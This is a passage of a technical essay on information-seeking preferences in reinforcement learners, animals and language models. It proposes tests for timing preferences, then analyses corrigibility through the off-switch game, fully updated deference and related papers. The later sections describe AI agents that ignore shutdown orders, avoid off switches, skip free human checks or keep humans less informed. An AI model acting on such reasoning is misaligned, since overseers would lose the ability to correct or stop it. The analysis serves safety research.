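The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 14.35%. Models trained with the bonus also asked fewer questions and repeated themselves less. On a murder-mystery task outside their training, they beat the outcome-trained models by 24.5 and 28.5 percentage points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus, because the outcome-trained models received the same credit for every turn, while the bonus-trained models received credit turn by turn. A bonus weight of λ = 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above.

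The bonus identity applies here with H_t = −log b_t, except for the cut-off at zero. Auzina and colleagues found that the cut-off made training more stable, but it also rewards a model for losing confidence and regaining it. If b goes from 0.5 to 0.1 and back, the changes add up to zero, but the bonus totals λ × 1.61. The published formula also rewards each question only for the gain on its own turn, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0 for the bonus. This pushes the model strongly towards questions that reveal a lot immediately, even when a less revealing question would lead to better ones later.

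*CIGPO* (2026) measures a similar gain for agents that read evidence over several turns, but uses no turn-level discounting. Over an episode, its bonuses add up to the total rise in the log probability of the correct answer, whichever turns produced the rise. It measures that probability with a frozen copy of the model, so the reward does not drift as training changes the agent's beliefs. *A²TGPO* (2026) instead uses the agent's own probability for the correct answer.

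*InfoPO* (2026) rewards a turn according to how much the probability of the agent's next action changes when the resulting observation is shown rather than hidden. An observation that doesn't affect this probability gets no bonus, so the bonus is closer to a reward for useful information, although a changed action need not be a better one. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards an assistant for each piece of information that a question draws from a user, up to a cap per question, and penalises long conversations. If the cap is three pieces, one question that draws out five gets a smaller bonus than two questions that draw out three and two. This gives the assistant an incentive to spread its requests over more questions, but the length penalty works against it.

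All of these agents learned things that helped them with their tasks, so their results do not show whether they would also seek information they could not use.

### Monkeys that choose early news

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two thirsty macaques choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. Either choice was followed a few seconds later by a large or small drink of water, with equal odds. After one colour, the monkeys saw a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while the symbol after the other colour was random. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other almost always chose it.

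The monkeys might have used the news to prepare to drink. A second task controlled for this by always showing a later symbol that revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before the drink arrived, so the choice affected only whether the monkey also found out sooner. Both monkeys still chose the earlier news. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys gradually switched their choices.

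Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 neurons that probably release dopamine. Many theories hold that such neurons signal reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal expected and what it now expects. A standard learner that uses these errors has no reason to prefer either colour. For one monkey, the drinks were 0.88 and 0.04 millilitres. Ignoring discounting, the informative symbols are worth those amounts, and their average of 0.46 is also the value of each random symbol. Yet the neurons fired more for the target that led to the informative symbols, and the difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that the brain treats information as a reward because early signals make learning faster. They add that TD(λ), a popular learning algorithm, actually produces a preference against advance information.

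*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports later tests of how much 565 people and four monkeys valued such news. People gave up an average of 1 cent per choice for news they could not use, or 17% of the average expected reward, and one monkey gave up 16%. All three monkeys tested on timing valued the news more when it came longer before the drink.

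These results fit an entropy bonus poorly. An even chance of a large or small reward has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Adding a middle reward with probability ½, and leaving ¼ for each extreme, raises the entropy to 1.04 nats but lowers the standard deviation. People and monkeys valued news about the first gamble more, so the spread of the rewards seemed to matter more than the entropy. A single exponential risk coefficient doesn't fit well either. The people were mostly risk-averse and the monkeys mostly risk-seeking, but both valued news more when the reward was more uncertain.

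The human figure is also an imperfect measure of a timing premium, because people paid 1.06 cents for news about uncertain rewards but still paid 0.72 cents when the reward was already certain. Neither recursive utility nor an entropy bonus gives any value to news about a certain reward. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted to see the payment confirmed.

### Explanations without a reward for information

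In *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in 'Observing Behavior'*, Beierholm and Dayan (2010) explain the monkeys' choices with an ordinary reward-prediction learner that sometimes loses track of the task, more often when its predicted reward is low. Suppose, for illustration, that it never lapses after the good symbol, lapses 10% of the time after a random one and half the time after the bad one, and learns a value of zero from each lapse. The informative target is then worth ½ × 0.88 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.45, and the random one is worth 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.41. The learner therefore prefers early information, although it assigns no value to information itself. Beierholm and Dayan expect the effect to be modest.

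Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, argue that recordings from another brain area do not support that account. They propose that animals enjoy waiting for a reward, and that good news makes the wait more enjoyable. The weight on this enjoyment is η₀ + c|δ|, where δ is the prediction error when the symbol appears, which is zero for an uninformative symbol. Suppose that A is the enjoyment of waiting for a reward that is sure to come, and that waiting for nothing brings neither pleasure nor dread. An even chance of the reward then brings ½η₀A without news and ½(η₀ + c|δ|)A with it, so the preference for news disappears if c is zero.

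This model also explains why pigeons prefer an informative option with a 50% chance of food to guaranteed food when the wait is long enough. It predicts that they will switch back to the guaranteed food at even longer delays, but animal experiments have not confirmed this. *The value of what's to come* reports that activity in the dopamine-rich midbrain in people tracks the prediction error from this kind of model.

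Information-seeking also varies across species, according to the review *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024). Pigeons and starlings choose informative options that yield a fifth of the reward of the alternative, while rats stop choosing them when it means giving up a lot of reward. Pigeons show little interest in signals that bring only bad news, which suggests that they are drawn to good news rather than to resolving uncertainty. Rats seek information even without a distinct signal for good news, although *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* notes that they pursue good news more readily than bad. Goldfish learned how the task worked but showed no preference for either option.

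Ajuwon and colleagues also describe a theory that Vasconcelos and others developed for starlings. In the wild, an animal that learns early that food is not coming can usually leave and look elsewhere, so it benefits from a habit of choosing early news. In the laboratory, the animal cannot leave, but the habit remains. An AI agent could acquire a similar habit without any information bonus if early news was nearly always useful during its training.

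## Testing a trained model for a timing preference

Starlings that keep choosing early news they cannot use show why a training objective may be a poor guide to a trained model. The objective determines how behaviour is scored during training. The resulting network scored well in the situations it met, but its choices elsewhere may follow a different rule. The objective's formula therefore predicts a timing preference only if the model has internalised the objective, meaning that its choices also fit the objective in situations outside its training.

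A model's timing preference may not match the one its training objective implies. A model trained on expected return may pick up the starlings' habit, while a model trained on the nested exponential objective may be neutral because it never had to choose between learning the same information earlier or later.

### What models acquire besides the objective

Language models also pick up preferences from text. Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, distinguish tendencies that developers deliberately instil through human feedback, such as caution and politeness, from unintended ones that come from the pretraining text. Many people write about how much they hate waiting for exam results, and a model could reproduce that attitude whatever its reward was.

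*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Qwen models for this kind of copying by varying the amount of the safe option in a choice and whether it was in a currency that people prefer. The two changes had effects of similar size on how often the models chose the safe option. The models still copied human preferences when doing so lowered expected value, but they did so less. Early and late news of the same payment have the same expected value, so copying could easily decide the choice between them.

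Developers can also deliberately train a preference into a model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned an open model on the utility function μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return and β sets the aversion to risk. The model's choices closely matched each β they aimed for. They caution that risk preferences measured on portfolios may not describe a model's behaviour in other settings.

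Even a very capable model could have a timing preference for news it cannot use, because sufficiently smart minds may not all become expected-utility maximisers. The essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* questions whether they do. It argues that the theorems behind this idea rely on idealisations, and that some models may act like such maximisers because they imitate descriptions of them.

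### How well models seek useful news

A tester needs to know how models handle useful information before interpreting their behaviour with useless information. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* using Collaborative Battleship, a two-player version of the board game. A Captain searches for hidden ships on an 8×8 grid, with up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions. A Spotter, who sees the whole board, answers the questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and language models then played on the same 18 boards.

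People acting as Spotters answered 92.5% of questions correctly. Fifteen models scored between 52.5%, close to guessing, and 92.8%. Letting the models reason step by step and write a short program for each question raised their accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average.

For Captains, Grand and colleagues measured the expected information gain of each question in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the true answer is "yes" with probability p and the Spotter errs 10% of the time, the gain is

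H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1)

where H(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The gain is highest, at 0.531 bits, when p is ½. People's questions averaged 0.351 bits. Having a model propose several questions and picking the most informative one raised the average by as much as 0.227 bits, to 94.2% of the maximum. For the small model Llama-4-Scout, this cut the share of questions that could reveal nothing from 18.5% to 0.2%.

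More informative questions did little for the weaker models' shooting. Their targeting score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.02 to 0.03. Much larger gains came when the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask. It asked a question only if

0.95 × (best chance of a hit expected after the answer) > best chance of a hit now

For example, if the best shot has a 30% chance of hitting, the question must be expected to raise that chance above 31.6%. With all these aids, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5.

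Under this rule, an answer has value only for the next shot, so the Captain never asks for information it cannot use. Without the rule, the weaker models used nearly all of their questions, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them at the start. People and GPT-5 asked roughly eight questions and saved some for later. Grand and colleagues attribute the early burst of questions to short-sighted play, though an observer might mistake it for a timing preference. The rule reduced this burst.

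In longer tasks, the value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 tasks whose instructions left something out and supplied the missing fact at set points along the way. They reason that the fact can lose value as the agent takes actions that depend on it and cannot be undone. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

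| | Never told | Told after 10% of the task | After 50% | After 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal missing | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Tool use, input missing | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Code repair, goal missing | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, input missing | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On the short tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal 10% of the way through and almost not at all by the halfway point. Even the latest clarifications helped with code repair, so the results do not support the general claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. On a third set of tasks, simulated office work, success was so rare that timing made little difference.

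Gulati and colleagues also let three models, all of which now have newer successors, ask questions whenever they chose in 100 office-work sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11%. The late questions are not evidence of a preference for late news, because a model may ask late if it did not detect earlier that something was missing.

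*Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest existing test with news that the model cannot use. Models filled in the missing letters of a word and could then ask to see the answer. They often did, although seeing it had no effect on their reward. But the models' curious behaviour changed with the prompt, and Wang and colleagues regard it as a by-product of human data and safety training rather than a real drive to explore. The game also compares news with no news, rather than early news with late news, and models give up nothing to see the answer. No published experiment appears to offer a language model a choice between early and late news of a fixed payoff when it cannot use the news.

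### A clean test

The theory suggests a test built around the 0-or-12 gamble. At the start, the model chooses whether to see the coin just before or just after it receives the sure 4. It cannot influence how the coin lands. Without the sure 4, a recursive agent with a square-root risk function would be indifferent to the timing, and the test would miss its preference.

After choosing, the model must have nothing left to decide. The tester removes its tools and notes and allows no output between the two dates, since hidden planning could make early news useful. Messages of the same length should arrive on both dates, one with the result and one without, so that both options require the same amount of reading. The form of the news should also stay fixed, since it may affect the choice. In an experiment by Lee, most people chose to learn uncertain values gradually but uncertain probabilities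 all at once. The Kreps–Porteus theory treats the two alike, and Lee explains the difference by proposing that people also care about how they process information.

The tester then measures how much each date is worth to the model. In one method, the tester asks for the most the model would pay for its preferred date, draws a random price, and sells the date at that price if it is below the stated maximum. Misstating the maximum can only hurt the agent, including a recursive one. In another method, the tester offers a series of choices in which one date comes with a slightly larger payment.

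A tester should ask a model both to choose between options and to price each one, because the two results often conflict. The post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models often chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one. Choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

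The prices should include small amounts above and below zero. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether to accept money for inconveniences such as waiting or walking. Most of the models undervalued or rejected offers of money for no inconvenience, and some described such an offer as suspicious. Free early news might arouse the same suspicion, so a model that refuses it does not necessarily prefer late news.

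Changing the stakes and the discount factor helps to identify the source of a preference. We calculated the following premiums for early news from the formulas for each objective, with γ = 0.9 unless stated:

| Objective | 0-or-12 gamble | All payments doubled | Coin decides nothing | Two-headed coin | 0-or-12 gamble, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recursive, φ(x) = √x | 1.66 | 3.32 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
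| Nested exponential, κ = −0.1 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information bonus with weight 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed reward of 0.1 for an early look | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A model that only imitates people may not match any of these rows, and its answers may depend more on the wording. Nielsen found that people's preferred date reversed when a compound lottery was described as an information structure, so the test should use both descriptions. A model may also answer differently if it detects signs of a test.

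Money promised in a prompt is not reward, so a model's answer may reflect what it has learned about people or about serving a user. A developer could test whether an objective causes a timing preference by training copies of one model that differ only in their objective or discount factor, then giving them gambles that were not in their training. If the premium they would pay for early news varies as the table predicts, the copies have probably internalised their objectives. If the premium is the same for every copy, the preference probably comes from something they share, such as their pretraining text.

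### Estimating the preference from choices

Economists have tried to infer a timing preference from ordinary decisions. Lu and colleagues reanalysed John Rust's 1987 data on Harold Zuercher, a manager who decided when to replace bus engines. In their model, Zuercher decides each month whether to pay for a new engine or keep the old one, whose maintenance cost rises with its mileage. Each bus also earns revenue that depends on how far it travels that month, which he does not know in advance. Lu and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about an engine's failure resolves earlier if he replaces it than if he keeps it.

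They use the recursive formula with exponential functions, which allow for months with a loss:

u(c) = (1 − exp(−sc))/s and φ(z) = (1 − (1 − sz)^(a/s))/a

The number s measures dislike of uneven payoffs across months, and a larger a means more aversion to risk. The curvature test gives a preference for early news when a is larger than s and for late news when s is larger. If the two are equal, the manager is neutral. Lu and colleagues can therefore test neutrality by estimating the model with and without the restriction a = s. They find (standard errors in brackets):

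| | Timing preference allowed | Neutrality imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk parameter a | 0.10 (0.51) | 0.15 (0.01) |
| Smoothing parameter s | 0.56 (0.02) | equal to a |
| Revenue coefficient | 0.053 (0.007) | 0.102 (0.083) |
| Maintenance coefficient | 0.108 (0.012) | 0.033 (0.002) |
| Log-likelihood | −299.44 | −300.81 |
| Sure monthly payment | $61.6 | $120 |

The estimates suggest a preference for late resolution, but the evidence is weak. A model that allows a timing preference fits better than a neutral one, but the improvement is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.097). The gap between s and a is 0.45, smaller than the standard error of a alone.

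The last row is the certainty equivalent of the uncertain monthly revenue. The table assigns the two amounts to the models as the paper's results section does, because that fits the revenue estimates; the paper's introduction swaps them. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to uncertainty being less unpleasant for someone who likes late resolution. But that should raise the payment needed to replace the uncertain revenue. A simpler explanation is that the neutral model's estimate of revenue per mile is 1.94 times as high, which nearly matches the factor of 1.95 between the payments. The gap in payments is therefore weak evidence about the timing preference itself.

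Zuercher never chose between early and late news with everything else held fixed. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed functions, a discount factor set at 0.9 and a fixed replacement cost. Lu and colleagues leave a full study of identification to later work. In their simulations, wrongly assuming that a manager is indifferent to when news arrives overstates his risk aversion if he prefers late news and understates it if he prefers early news.

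Someone testing a language model can offer the two dates directly. With an open model, the tester can also read the logits, the internal scores that determine the probability of each possible answer. Buchanan and Foster estimate risk aversion from the difference between two options' logits, and we can adapt their equation to timing:

logit of first option − logit of second option = q + mD + wE

D is how much more the first option pays, and E is 1 if the first option has early news and −1 if it has late news. The number q measures any bias towards the option listed first. The timing premium, w/m, is the amount of money that offsets the effect of early news. For closed models, a tester can estimate the same ratio from repeated choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to infer what models acting as travel assistants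 would pay for features of a trip.

The position term matters because Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option in the list could change the value a model attached to it. Position mostly affects choices when the model is close to indifferent, as it will be in a timing test with a small premium. Suppose m = 2, w = 0.3 and q = 0.5, so the true premium is 0.15. With equal payments and a temperature of 1, the model picks early news 69% of the time when it is listed first but only 45% of the time when it is listed second. A tester who always listed early news second would conclude that the model prefers late news.

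Finally, the tester should check the method on models whose preferences are known. The tester could fine-tune one copy of a model to have the values of the square-root agent, which prefers early news, and another to have the values of the φ(x) = x² agent, which prefers late news. If the test cannot recover these copies' premiums on new gambles, finding no premium in an ordinary model is not good evidence that the model is neutral.

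## Human approval as a source of information

When an agent asks a person for approval, the answer is useful because a refusal can stop an action that would have done harm. An agent defers when it waits for a human decision even though it could act on its own. Some researchers argue that an agent unsure of what people want will defer for the same reason it would accept any other free and useful information.

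### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

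Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which turns the formula into

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching off, and the second is the loss it avoids by waiting instead of acting at once. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better than both whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

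Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from avoiding bookings Alice would reject, which have probability 0.4 and an average loss of 20. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is already 90% sure that Alice wants the room, and asking is worth 40.5, compared with 40 for booking at once.

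Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the theorem that free information cannot hurt an expected-utility agent. The reasoning works only because the human's decision depends on U. If a random fault blocked 40% of bookings, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the first example, and the assistant would do better to book at once.

### Mistakes and costs

Now suppose that the 90%-sure assistant sometimes gets the wrong answer, because Alice misspeaks or hides what she wants. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

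0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. Neth points out that the assistant still satisfies every condition of the theorem on free information. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but it would book the room even if she said no. Deferring differs from learning because an agent that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer.

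Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which is steep when the human responds sharply to the action's value, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the human is discerning. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

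A designer could strengthen the robot's deference by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Asking also takes people's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that deference can fail if feedback carries a penalty, the human errs, or the game repeats. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), asking is worthwhile only when the value of the human's correction exceeds the combined penalties for asking and for the human's review. The 90%-sure assistant gains 0.5 by asking, so it would not ask if the penalty were above 0.5.

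Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent that can ask about a person's preferences any number of times. Each question lowers its total reward by 1, and each ordinary action adds between 0 and 1. They prove that the agent's shortfall from the best possible result grows in proportion to the time elapsed if it keeps asking at a fixed rate, or if it explores for a fixed period and then stops for good. In their setting, a good agent should therefore ask less and less often but never stop entirely.

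### Fully updated deference

The main objection to the off-switch argument is that the human's decision may not be the only source of the information. Suppose the hotel assistant can work out Alice's exact utility from her old messages. Once it has read them, it will book exactly when the booking is good for her. This is worth 18, the same as asking, so asking adds nothing.

If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, asking is worth 0.98 × 18 − 0.02 × 8 = 17.48. The assistant would give up to 0.52 to avoid being bound by her answer. An agent that expects to learn more later also has a reason to resist shutdown now, since it cannot use that knowledge if it is off. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can about what people want, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer.

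Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture". A designer who relies on the off-switch argument therefore has to consider everything else the agent can read, infer or test.

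How much this matters depends on whether the agent's final beliefs are right. If the assistant has worked out Alice's utility, she loses nothing when it stops asking. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a mistaken AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is not sure which colour that is. This AI has a reason to ask about the colour, but if every goal it considers possible involves paperclips, it has no reason to accept shutdown when humans object to them.

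### Uncertainty or expected information gain

The blog post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, by michaelcohen (about 2019), argues for focusing on how much an agent expects to learn rather than on how uncertain it is about the utility function. Even a very uncertain agent, if it expects no observation to change its beliefs, acts as though it had a single known utility function, the probability-weighted average of the candidates. On this view, an agent is cautious because it expects to learn. The post measures how much it expects to learn by the expected information gain over the next few steps, and warns that this gain falls towards zero as the agent gains experience.

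In the comments, Rohin Shah agreed that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn. Shah still spoke of uncertainty because it describes the change to the code, which replaces a single reward function with a distribution over several. Wei Dai linked to two earlier attempts to base safety on uncertain utility and thought neither looked very promising.

The formula for Δ supports michaelcohen's view over the original intuition, but information gain is not quite the right measure either, because the agent has a reason to wait only if an answer might change what it does. Suppose Alice will state her utility to the nearest whole number before the assistant decides. If it could be anything from −40 to 60, her answer is worth 8 to the assistant. If it could be anything from 10 to 110, her answer is worth nothing, because the assistant will book in any case. The uncertainty and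 the expected information gain are about 4.6 nats in both cases.

Shah did not find fully updated deference a compelling objection and raised two others. It is hard to write down a set of possible utility functions that is sure to include the true one, and to specify how human behaviour should count as evidence for each. If someone solved both problems, Shah would be content for the AI to maximise expected utility even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. It would be "aligned but not corrigible", where a corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. michaelcohen replied that the agent would also need to understand the true utility function well by the time it stopped learning much.

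### Models that leave out the truth

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an AI may ignore human instructions when the true utility function is not among those it considers. In one example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and tells the AI what to do. But in 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That would be either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the AI takes the risky action whatever the human says.

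The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the human then loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Carey then adds an off switch in several ways:

| Design | What the faulty AI does | Best expected result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey a shutdown order | ignores the order | negative |
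| The program forces it to obey | shuts down | 0.9 |
| The program forces it to obey, but the AI can avoid the state where the switch works | avoids that state | negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as does an AI without the error | 0 |

Carey also tries giving the AI a reward for shutdown exactly equal to what it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the AI even slightly better off.

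The faulty AI is uncertain about θ and can learn it from the human, but it assigns zero probability to its formula having the wrong sign, so nothing the human says can change its choice. A shutdown order that relies on the AI's uncertainty only protects against errors the AI considers possible, but designers want an off switch mainly for errors nobody foresaw.

### A risk-seeking agent that skips a free check

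These arguments all assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Neth observes that agents like Buchak's, which sometimes refuse free evidence, may not defer either. An agent with a timing preference has a different reason not to defer. The following result is derived here from the nested exponential value of Jonnalagadda and colleagues.

Suppose that an action pays either 10 or −L at step 2, with equal odds, where L is positive. A human can check it for free, and the agent hears the verdict at step 1. The verdict is always correct. If it is favourable, the action goes ahead and pays 10, and otherwise the agent gets 0. An agent that skips the check learns the result only when the payment arrives. Since the nested objective applies κγ to news one step early and κ to news that comes with the payment, the two options are worth

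Wait: γ² CE_κγ[10 or 0]

Act at once: γ² CE_κ[10 or −L]

With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| κ | Wait | Act, L = 0.2 | Act, L = 1 | Act, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.17 | 2.96 | 2.48 | −75.39 |
| 0 | 4.05 | 3.97 | 3.65 | −36.45 |
| 0.1 | 4.93 | 4.98 | 4.81 | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 6.87 | 6.99 | 6.98 | 6.98 |

A risk-averse agent waits whatever the size of L, because the check removes the loss and also brings the early news it prefers. A risk-seeking agent has to weigh the removed loss against news that comes sooner than it would like. For κ = 0.1, setting the two values equal gives

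½e + ½e^(−0.1L) = (½ + ½e^0.9)^(1/0.9) ≈ 1.838

and so L ≈ 0.42. The agent skips the check if L is smaller than that.

With κ = 0.5, the agent skips the check at any L. As L grows, the value of acting at once falls only to 0.81 × (10 − (log 2)/0.5) ≈ 6.98, which is still above 6.87. For this agent, early news lowers the value of the gamble by 0.12, while removing even an enormous loss raises it by only 0.01. The agent goes from skipping some checks to skipping all of them at κ ≈ 0.29.

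Both risk-seeking agents would wait if timing made no difference to them. Each would then apply the same coefficient to both options, and waiting pays 10 or 0, which is never worse than the 10 or −L from acting and is better half the time. This holds without discounting and under the static objective. With κ = 0.5 and L = 100, the static values are 6.75 for waiting and 6.71 for acting.

These margins are small, and the result depends heavily on the set-up. The check must be free and accurate and must not delay the payment. The agent must obey the verdict, have no other use for it, and choose exactly as the formula prescribes. If the agent could see the result of its own action at step 1, skipping the check would no longer postpone the news, so it would wait for the check. It would also accept a human veto at step 1 if it learned of the decision only at step 2, because it objects to hearing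 the verdict early, not to the human's power to stop it.

The numbers are sensitive too:

- With γ = 0.99, the threshold for κ = 0.1 falls from 0.42 to 0.04, although a gap of about ten steps between the verdict and the payment restores most of the effect.
- If the good outcome pays 1 instead of 10, an agent with κ = 0.1 skips the check only when L is below about 0.003.
- Under the approximate training method that Jonnalagadda and colleagues tested, an agent with κ = 0.5 would skip the check only when L is below about 0.31, instead of at any L.

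For κ = 0.1, a charge of about 0.09 for asking would discourage the agent as much as the early news does, so the ordinary cost of human review could easily matter more than timing. An agent with κ = 0.5 values an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 100 at almost 7, so few people would want to give it risky decisions in the first place.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues give each side private information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), and look for the best pair of human and AI policies when both sides want the same outcome.

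In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has written suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user cannot tell which code it has written. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, since accepting has an average payoff of −1, and a user with version 2.0 should accept, since the average is 2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. The AI and the user do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The average payoff is then 1 for old code and 2.5 for new code, because users with version 1.0 refuse new code. The overall expected payoff is 7/4, the best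 possible.

When the AI asks here, the user also learns that the code is new. If the AI could say which code it had written, always asking would give a payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, the AI can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing relevant that the human does not. The AI never needs to defer if the human has no relevant information of their own, which is the situation of an agent that has fully updated.

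Between these extremes, giving the human more information can reduce deference. In a variant, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI always to ask, which yields a payoff of 1. If the user can see the whole number, always asking yields 7/6, but the payoff rises to 4/3 if the AI runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B code. The user then knows that every question is about type B code and can block it only on version 1.0. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the AI less information can make it defer less.

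Better but still limited communication can also make the AI defer less. The full version of the paper (2024) constructs games in which allowing the AI one extra message makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting. More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games, so the AI defers less because doing so serves the goal it shares with the human. This is reassuring only if the goal in the model captures what the human wants.

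The guarantee about payoffs also fails if the human does not consider what the AI's question implies. Giving the human more information can then lower the payoff, which may give the AI a reason to keep the human less informed. Garber and colleagues assume free feedback and a single round, and leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

Other proposals make an agent defer without relying on its uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its AI learns from rewards when to ask. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five utility functions in strict order of priority. Deference and keeping the off switch usable rank above the task reward, so no gain on the task can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that this ordering makes the agent corrigible in a single round of Garber and colleagues'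 game, where an agent that maximises only the shared payoff sometimes acts without asking.

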